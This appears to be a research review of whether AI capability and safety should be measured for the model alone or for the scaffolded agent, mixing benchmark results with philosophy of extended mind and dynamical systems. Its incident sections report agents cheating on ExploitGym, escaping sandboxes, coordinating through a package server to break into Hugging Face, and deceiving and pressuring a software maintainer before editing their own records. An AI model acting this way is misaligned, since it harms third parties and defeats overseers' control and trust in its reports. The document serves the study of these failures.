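On the sycophancy test, the pooled score under map-reduce rose by only 0.4 points, but results varied widely between models. The table shows how often each model didn't simply agree with the user. It leaves out Gemini because the provider had served a different model for those questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
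| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

Map-reduce made Opus much more likely to agree with users and nearly tripled Llama 4's rate of independent answers. The average across the five models showed almost no effect because the losses of Opus and DeepSeek nearly cancelled the gains of the other three.

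Part of the explanation may be that the models sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinions in the sub-questions they wrote. Opus did so on about half the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. When the sub-questions left these details out, Opus answered independently 46.0% of the time, close to its direct score, and Llama 4 did so 35.8% of the time, far above its direct score. When the sub-questions included them, the rates were 18.7% and 12.4%. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

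The scaffold with a critic also had a trade-off that the averages obscured. It raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6% but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer. A critic that looks for bias and unsupported claims may help a model avoid misconceptions but also push it towards "cannot be determined" when the passage gives the answer.

### How far the findings conflict

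The small average changes that Gringras found are compatible with a large fall in refusals. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, or 4.8% of the total. If a scaffold had cut refusals on those questions by 20 points, the pooled score would have fallen by about

0.048 × 20 ≈ 1 point

which is still within the margin for calling two scaffolds equivalent. The combined refusal test can hide such a fall too, because three quarters of its requests were harmless. Under map-reduce, the overall score on that test improved by 8.4 points, while Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

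The ReAct loop also gave the models little opportunity to act. Its tools, a calculator and a scratchpad, couldn't transfer money or expose a patient's records, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable records contained a tool call. In the rest, the model replied once, much as it did without a scaffold. The result is good evidence that a light scaffold usually doesn't change benchmark answers, but the runs didn't test the conditions in which Rodríguez and colleagues found the largest drops.

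In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) scored answers rather than actions, as Gringras did, but used only harmful requests. A typical request included a picture of a pickpocket at work and asked how to do the same. Eleven models answered with and without a ReAct loop whose tools could enlarge the image, label its contents, read text in it or run code on it.

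Every model refused fewer harmful requests when it had the tools. The share they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and the increase for individual models ranged from 2.3 to 12.6 points. The share rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. Tools can therefore weaken refusals even when the only possible harm is in the written answer.

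The content of the tool results seems to have mattered little. Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original image, and the failure rate barely changed (34.0% versus 34.2%). They suggest that tool results make the harmful request less prominent. In support, they found that failures became more common with more tool calls, and that repeating the original request and image just before the final answer led to more refusals.

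The second finding is stronger evidence than the first. A model that is already going to refuse has little need to examine the image further, so the number of tool calls may partly result from the coming refusal. The second finding comes from an intervention, in which repeating the request improved refusals in all the models tested.

These results are largely compatible. A light scaffold can preserve most benchmark answers while an agent with relevant tools refuses fewer harmful requests, and both bodies of work found differences between models that an average would hide. They disagree mainly about the size of the effect. The increases for the flagship models in the image experiment were about 2 to 5 points, far below the drops of 15.5 to 84.4 points among the open-weight models that Rodríguez and colleagues told to act. The models, requests, instructions and scoring all differed, so these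 results can't show how much of that gap comes from scoring actions instead of answers. Running the flagship models on identical requests, once in chat and once with tools that could carry them out, would give a much better estimate.

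## What has appeared only in long or connected runs?

The experiments on refusals used short runs in closed test environments. In 2026, agents also ran for days, reached the live internet and found ways to contact one another. Some did things that had not appeared in earlier tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. It attributes the failures to persistence, since a model that keeps working has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A short test of an agent could miss such failures as easily as a test of the model alone.

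### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a scaffold with lasting memory and told each in the system prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. After each cycle, the scaffold restarted the model with its earlier messages and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store and search its notes and write to a human operator, who mostly just answered its messages. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the scaffold.

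Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, an o3 agent read about ant colonies, designed a search algorithm, wrote a simulation of it and then found four bugs in its own program. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle.

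Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all their runs. If patterns had been assigned to runs at random, with the same overall frequencies, that many models would have been fully consistent only about 3% of the time. But Szeider used sampling settings that strongly favour the most probable token, so three runs from the same prompt were nearly repeats. Even so, Grok's three runs all differed under the same kind of settings, so agreement wasn't guaranteed.

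The experiment had no comparison run without the memory or the loop, so it doesn't show that either one produced the patterns. A single reply might have been enough to identify the patterns. Szeider reports that the agents with projects set themselves tasks immediately, and that the philosophical ones began examining their own nature just as quickly. The prompt may have encouraged the second group by stating that the model existed in cycles. The later work, such as finding bugs in a program written earlier, did require several cycles.

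None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because these agents had only ten cycles and almost nothing to act on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, with the usual filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

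METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Many of the tasks had no solution, because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that a shared server for software packages could hold text that other agents would see. One agent posted a request for help there about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

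Most of this activity was aimed at cheating. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted them. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and assumed that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. As part of that search, they went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find clues about the scoring.

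About 700 agents joined the attack. They found login credentials that users had accidentally made public, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and copied private code and data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

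### What coordination contributed

METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Sharing is the simplest reason. Suppose an intrusion requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any given one. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about

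1,200 × 0.005³ = 0.00015

or 0.015%. If every discovery becomes available to everyone, the group needs only one discoverer for each step, and its chance of success is

(1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.993

The group almost always succeeds, even though no agent is better than before. The calculation assumes that the agents' efforts are independent, so it overestimates the group's chance of success when the agents are copies of the same model that read the same notes and often duplicate each other's work.

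The agents also ran experiments that a lone agent would have had no reason to try. In some, an agent deliberately risked ruining its own run so that the others could learn how the test responded. Some agents recruited volunteers with little budget left, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. The group could use the result even if it arrived after the volunteer had failed.

Some agents began managing others. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

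METR's conclusion is still a judgement, because nobody ran the same tasks with isolated agents. The group of agents never found a general way around the scoring, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and suspects that the model may have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

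One agent working largely by itself could also get quite far. The next morning, the agent that had found working credentials for Hugging Face also discovered the first way to extract data from its servers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusion to "an instance" of the internal model. If that means a single agent, coordination mattered less than METR's account suggests, at least for the break-in.

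### What single agents had already shown

Agents were willing to break rules before the message board existed, and they didn't need a large group to start. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet from files that it couldn't open without internet access, so it tried to get online by attacking the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file, and the next day a third used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it.

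OpenAI later found that such conduct had become more common during training. One agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task. Some agents also learned to leave messages for others in places nobody had intended for communication. OpenAI trained the internal model while an earlier message board was in use, so by July the model's weights may already have encoded a habit that began in connected runs.

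The habit was more visible on harder tasks and in longer runs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to probe their surroundings and eventually join the board.

OpenAI describes no test from before the incident that was designed to measure this propensity. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a flaw, and OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily models compromise infrastructure only after the incident. The earlier warnings came from watching agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the package server as a message board. Staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the server and closed some of the gaps, then resumed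 the tests three days later.

A tester could have reproduced part of what happened with the model alone, by copying an agent's record, including the board's messages, into a prompt and asking for the next action. The model might well have joined in. But those messages existed only because agents had run together long enough to write them. Testing the model alone could therefore confirm such a tendency once someone knew what to look for, but it was a poor way to discover it.

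### Runs on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case in which the evaluators had allowed internet access. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times without the developers' filters.

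In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

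The percentages for the two models are less certain than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Information therefore carried over between runs through the internet, although AISI had started each run separately. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

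The setup also made such actions more likely. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But those mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way even with the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people rather than part of the exercise.

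AISI had tested models for hacking ability in this way before. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Evaluators could have used a questionnaire to ask a model whether it would deceive a volunteer to complete a task, but the comparisons of chat and agent conduct suggest that the answer might not have predicted what the agent did. A model-only test could more easily have shown that the model could write a persuasive message under a false name, but it would not have included a maintainer who objected or a history that the agent could then edit.

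Such a test doesn't necessarily need a live network. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI has also used simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to make unauthorised attacks through software that others depend on. Realistic simulations can therefore bring out at least some of this conduct without exposing real people to it.

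A test meant to be offline may still be connected. Mint also describes a training run on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

### Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also find this kind of conduct before they release a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

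According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before a task was finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. The same persistence had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

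These were almost certainly tests of an agent with tools, because a model that only answers questions can't use outside services and has no actions to misreport. Neither Digital Trends nor Mint describes the scaffold, the length of the runs or whether several agents worked together, so it's unclear how closely the tests resembled the conditions of the July incidents.

The case is good evidence that testing can reveal such conduct without an accident or public use. It doesn't show that evaluating the model alone would have been enough. OpenAI had also spent two months investigating agents that had exceeded their scope before it tested the model, so it probably knew much better what to look for than it had in early July.

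### The limits of incident evidence

An incident can show that a system is able to do something, but finding the cause usually requires a matched run, in which the same model gets the same task with one part of its surroundings changed. For the Hugging Face attack, a useful experiment would give agents either solvable or impossible tasks and have them work either alone or with a message board, with the same total budget in all four combinations. METR could not try this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights.

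The nearest substitute is an experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident. When OpenAI used the scaffold and system prompt from one of its products, the propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its level with the plainer prompts used for research models. If the result holds up, a system's propensity can change more than a hundredfold without changing the model. But the experiment was preliminary and changed the scaffold and prompt together. OpenAI's report also calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. OpenAI wrote that the propensity "can drop" this far, which suggests the figure describes a favourable case rather than an average.

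Both July incidents also took place in faulty setups. OpenAI had given its agents impossible tasks and a shared server that let them communicate, while AISI had used some incorrect prompts and had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. These faults limit what the incidents show about an agent with a clear task and well-designed controls. The evidence is still relevant to ordinary use, where links break, instructions conflict and some tasks can't be done. For example, the agent that attacked the package server in May had been working on a spreadsheet.

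It is hard to estimate how common such conduct is, because METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion. They provide little evidence about agents that did neither. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. The 1,200 on the board would be 6% of the total if it launched 20,000 and 2% if it launched 60,000.

OpenAI and AISI both discovered what had happened after alerts about unusual activity on their systems. Conduct that set off no alert could have gone unnoticed, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar cases. But long runs in which nothing goes wrong rarely lead to a public report.

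Companies also have some control over what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from its report. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where its report notes otherwise. But it acknowledges that when it made judgement calls in drafting and editing, it considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. AISI investigated its own incident and plans to have METR review it independently.

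## Do embodied and extended theories of mind place capability in the whole system?

In the incidents of July 2026, a shared server, impossible tasks and faulty prompts all influenced what the agents did. Long before language models, some philosophers and researchers in AI had argued that intelligent behaviour depends on much more than what is inside the head. If they were right, there may be a general reason to expect a test of the model alone to miss something. But people draw three different claims from their work:

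- **Dependence:** how well a person, animal or machine performs depends causally on its surroundings.
- **Constitution:** some of those surroundings are part of the thinking itself.
- **Measurement:** to find out what a system can do, a tester should measure the whole system.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A sprinter runs more slowly on sand than on a track, but that doesn't show that the track is part of her. Whether her coach should time her on sand depends on where she will race.

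### An ant on a beach and robots in an office

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, described an ant crossing a beach in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon hypothesised that the ant itself is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour mostly reflects the complexity of the beach.

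He regarded this as an empirical hypothesis. To test it, a researcher attributes a few simple properties to the ant and checks whether they account for its behaviour on that beach and on similar ones. Suppose the ant heads for its nest and turns left whenever a pebble blocks its way. It will walk straight across flat sand and zigzag among pebbles. Anyone who knows the rule and where the pebbles are can predict its path across a beach it has never visited.

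The ant is therefore a good example of a creature's dependence on its surroundings, but also of how to study a creature separately from them. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that the ant became a classic example for people who believe the mind extends into the world, although Simon preferred models in which thinking consists of manipulating symbols.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in separating intelligence from internal models. In a conventional robot, one part builds a detailed map of the room, another plans a route, and a third drives the wheels. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided the robot into parts that ran in parallel, each producing an activity such as avoiding obstacles. Each part was connected directly to the world through perception and action, and communicated little with the others. The robots worked without supervision in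 ordinary offices. If somebody moved a chair, they sensed the room again instead of correcting a map, which Brooks described as using the world as its own model.

A test of what such a robot had stored would miss nearly everything it could do. The robot could move among the chairs without hitting one, even though it had no record of where they were. This is a strong case for measuring a whole system, but it depends on how little the robot stores. Language models are close to the opposite extreme. Opus 5 has so much stored in its weights that it could earn full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad without looking anything up.

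Brooks wanted to base AI research on mobile robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that operating systems and databases can also serve as real environments for agents. Today's coding agents work in such environments. An agent that runs a program to see what it does, or reopens a file in case it has changed, uses the computer much as Brooks's robots used the office. Asking the model what the file contains would test whether it could guess or remember the contents, which an agent that can open the file doesn't need to do.

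### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended the constitution claim in 1998. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers argued that in such cases the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking.

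They relied on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that a process in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if people would readily count it as thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same idea to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

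Not everything a person consults would qualify. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary.

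A critic can also apply the parity principle in reverse. Few people would say Inga was remembering an address if she looked it up in a notebook, so perhaps Otto isn't remembering when he does it either. We would have to decide whether minds can extend before choosing which version to use, so the principle doesn't settle the question by itself.

Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who is identical to him from the skin inwards, but whose notebook wrongly gives the museum's address as 51st Street, so the twin walks there. Two copies of one AI model with different memory files can likewise behave differently, and no test of the weights would reveal the difference.

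In "The Extended Mind," Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that real thinking consists only of what people carry with them everywhere, a "Naked Mind" without notebooks or calculators. They rejected this definition because a person can carry a calculator too. But they agreed that the brain, or the brain and body, provides a portable set of basic resources that is interesting in its own right. A developer who wants to know what a model will contribute to many different products has a similar reason to test it alone.

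### Does coupling make something part of thinking?

*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) reprints the 1998 paper alongside "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a reply by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They accept that people depend on notebooks and pencils, and that a person and a tool can continually affect each other, but they argue that this coupling doesn't make the notebook part of anyone's thinking. They mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician.

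Adams and Aizawa also proposed ways to tell thinking from the things it uses. They believe that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Human memory also follows patterns that notebooks don't. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle.

Clark replied that he had never claimed a pencil or notebook could think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. In his view, an object becomes part of a person's thinking because of the role it plays there, and coupling matters because it lets the object play that role. He also thought that requiring the quirks of human memory was too restrictive, since a creature without them might still remember things.

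This answers the joke about the pencil, but it leaves open which roles count as thinking. Adams and Aizawa want to define thinking by how human minds work, while Clark wants a broader definition based on what a process does. An experiment can show how much Otto relies on his notebook, but probably not which definition to use.

### Measuring a system without settling where its mind ends

The measurement claim doesn't depend on who wins that dispute. Drivers can wear their glasses for an eyesight test because it checks whether they can see well enough on the road, while an optician tests the same eyes without glasses to choose the lenses. Neither examiner has to decide whether glasses are part of seeing. Similarly, a tester who wants to know whether an agent can break into a network should give it the tools it would have, whether or not a command line can be part of a mind.

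Clark and Chalmers's four features would be a poor guide to what such a test should include, because they exclude anything that an agent seldom consults or doesn't already trust. During AISI's tests in July, some agents found public messages that an earlier agent had left, and used that agent's accounts. The messages changed what the agents did, although they were nothing like Otto's notebook, which he had written himself and consulted every day. A command that deletes a database may matter more than an agent's daily notes, even if the agent uses it only once a year.

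A model's dependence on a scaffold doesn't by itself justify measuring the whole system every time. Suppose model A scores 40% without a scaffold and model B scores 50%. If a scaffold adds 30 points to each, they score 70% and 80%. Both depend heavily on the scaffold, but the test without it ranked them correctly, and a tester who knew the size of the gain could predict both scores. If the scaffold instead adds 45 points to A and 20 to B, they score 85% and 70%, and the ranking from the test without it is wrong.

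Measuring the whole system therefore matters most when we can't predict its performance from tests of its parts. Simon's ant shows that such prediction is sometimes possible. Starace's results on GAIA show that it can be difficult with agents, since switching from ReAct to a single plan followed by execution lowered Haiku's score on the harder questions but raised Opus's. We have to find such differences by experiment because no theory of mind can tell us what they are.

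Adams and Aizawa's distinction is more useful for deciding whether to credit a result to the model or to a tool, such as the calculator in the multiplication example.

### Language models and autonomous agency

If Otto loses his notebook, he can still walk, talk and want to see an exhibition. A language model has much less to rely on. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, point out that its internal state depends entirely on the contents of its context window. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses photographs, notes and written instructions to pursue his goals.

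A model thus depends on its scaffold even more than Otto depends on his notebook. It is harder to assess whether the scaffold constitutes part of the model's mind, because the argument about Otto concerns how far an existing mind extends, and people disagree about whether a language model has a mind at all.

Barandiaran and Almendros ask a related question, whether a model is an autonomous agent. They take three conditions from embodied and enactive theories, which explain minds through how living things maintain themselves and act. The system must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual, have norms of its own, and be the source of its interaction with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it changes its movement to reach more.

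Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions because people build and maintain it, and its goals come from training and the prompt. It meets the third only in part. A prompt has to start it, but its outputs become part of its later inputs, so it has some influence on what happens next. A scaffold with memory and tools increases that influence. They conclude that a model is an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that can hold a conversation, rather than an autonomous agent.

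Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion about agency has little effect on how to test a scaffolded model. Their conditions concern whether a system has purposes of its own, which they explicitly separate from how well it performs. Engineers use "agent" in a weaker sense, for any system that produces outputs and receives the results in a loop. If such a system deleted a company's backups, Barandiaran and Almendros would call the deletion an operation, not an action, but the company would still lose its backups.

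They also observe that a chat user can ignore a wrong answer or steer the conversation back on course, so the user and the model together tolerate mistakes better than a model working unattended. They illustrate the danger with a cake recipe followed with 98% accuracy, which could still end with a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. The system that matters therefore sometimes includes a person. If a tester quietly corrects a model during a conversation, the result will overstate how well the model would work alone.

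### The boundary between model and runtime

René Descartes held that mind and body are separate. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows his name for the boundary between a trained model and its runtime, the paper's word for the scaffold. The name refers to how agents are built and implies nothing about their minds. The model sends and receives text or other tokens in a format the runtime can interpret. The runtime holds the permissions, the memory format, and the rules for stopping or retrying. These reach the model only if the runtime writes them into the model's input.

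The paper observes that agents differ from the usual examples in the debate about extended minds. Philosophers mostly discussed aids such as notebooks and calculators, which supplement what a person can already do. In an agent, engineers use components outside the model for memory, part of the choice of actions, and the connection to the external world.

A brain has no comparable functional boundary between the parts that make predictions and those that move muscles, store memories and process the senses. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep posture and breathing steady, while slower ones adjust them. These circuits exchange signals continuously, without first translating them into words. A researcher can't replace the part of a brain that predicts with another and see how the same body behaves.

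A tester can separate an AI agent's model from its scaffold almost completely. The model's whole input can be stored as a file, so the tester can run the model a thousand times from the same point, change one sentence, or put a different model behind the same interface. Unlike a person, who may remember a test when taking it again, a model with fixed weights retains nothing from earlier runs unless the scaffold supplies it. Language models may therefore be easier to study apart from their surroundings than the people and animals these theories were meant to explain.

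Researchers can also look inside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. The textbook finds almost no evidence of this kind about agents, and most of the evidence about models without scaffolds comes from small models and narrow tasks.

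### Abilities that belong to the system

The same textbook discusses whether researchers studying an ability should analyze the model, the system, or the system together with its environment. An ability that a model lacks may appear once it has a scaffold. For example, models at first failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With added steps for explicit reasoning and checking, they played reasonably well.

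Finding one's way around a city is another example. Models trained on records of taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but they did much worse after unusual, though valid, detours. When researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' predictions, it was full of impossible streets. An agent could instead keep a correct map in a file and consult it. van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the model of the world would then be a property of the system, and that people could inspect it. The agent might not use the file well, however. They note that agents still struggle to keep track of where things are over long periods, as in the computer game NetHack.

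Neither example requires the constitution claim. The map file improves the agent's route whether it is part of the agent's thinking or something the agent reads. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that researchers discussing the same ability refer to different units. One researcher might report that a model can't navigate and another that it can, and both could be right if only the second had supplied a map.

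### What the interface leaves out

A tester who studies only what passes between the model and the runtime can miss events on either side. If a spending limit exists only in the runtime's code, the model can't take it into account. A test of the model may show that it would order goods worth €50,000, but not that the runtime would block the order. Conversely, a harmless-looking output may set off a tool that does more than its description suggests.

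The interface also discards information. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to a reply that deletes a file and 45% to one that asks the user first. If the runtime draws the first reply, it receives only the command to delete. The command doesn't show that the choice was close unless engineers arranged to pass on the probabilities. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this narrow channel as a bottleneck. Engineers can widen it by adding signals such as confidence scores, but they first have to know which signals matter.

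Changes to the interface format can also matter. The paper warns that a seemingly trivial fix to a tool or prompt may close a large elicitation gap, which would be a safety risk because it makes the effects of an update harder to anticipate. The warning is based on earlier research, and the paper reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The boundary may also become less useful to outsiders. When developers train models on the results of long tasks with tools, a model can learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, behavior that engineers used to write into the runtime. A developer can then study this behavior in the weights, although much of it would show only over several steps. According to the paper, this trend will probably continue, and companies may increasingly release a model and its scaffold as one product. Outside testers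 would then have to measure the product as a whole, even if its developer could still separate the two.

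## What does the dynamical-systems argument establish?

A tester can separate a model from its scaffold, but when they run together, each affects what the other does next. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and robotics researchers have used dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, to argue that an agent and its environment should be studied as one system. Unlike the debate about extended minds, this argument uses equations, so small examples can show exactly what a test of one part would miss.

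### States, paths and feedback

The state of a system at a given moment is the value of everything about it that can change. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. A trajectory is the path the state follows over time. A resting state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, as a hanging pendulum does, and unstable if the system moves away, as a pencil balanced on its point does. An attractor is a state or repeating cycle that nearby trajectories approach, and a system can have several.

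Two systems are coupled when each continually affects how the other changes. A thermostat and a room are coupled because the room's temperature controls the heater and the heater changes the temperature. A thermometer in the sea is not coupled to it in this sense, because the sea warms the thermometer but the thermometer has almost no effect on the sea.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's best-known example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. An engineer today might write a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and repeats, but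 Watt's device has no such steps.

Van Gelder described the arms with the equation

θ″ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is friction. The first term is the outward effect of spinning, the second is the pull of gravity and the third is the drag at the hinges. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve setting, which depends on θ. Each equation therefore contains a quantity that the other one determines.

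Van Gelder concluded that the governor controls the engine without calculating anything or manipulating a symbol for the engine's speed. He proposed that minds might work similarly, as dynamical systems rather than digital computers. But he limited this hypothesis to people and other animals, and took no position on whether a digital computer could think. The hypothesis therefore doesn't cover AI agents, which exchange separate tokens in separate steps, although the mathematics of coupling applies to them too.

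His example also shows how much an engineer can learn from one part. Suppose someone disconnects the governor from the valve, as van Gelder did in his own explanation, and turns the spindle at a constant speed. The arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel, at

cos θ = *g* / (*l*(*n*ω)²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 60° at one turn per second and 39° at 0.8 turns per second. An engineer can work out whether a connected engine will run steadily by combining these angles with the friction and the engine's response to the valve, but not from the angles alone.

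### Agent and environment as two systems

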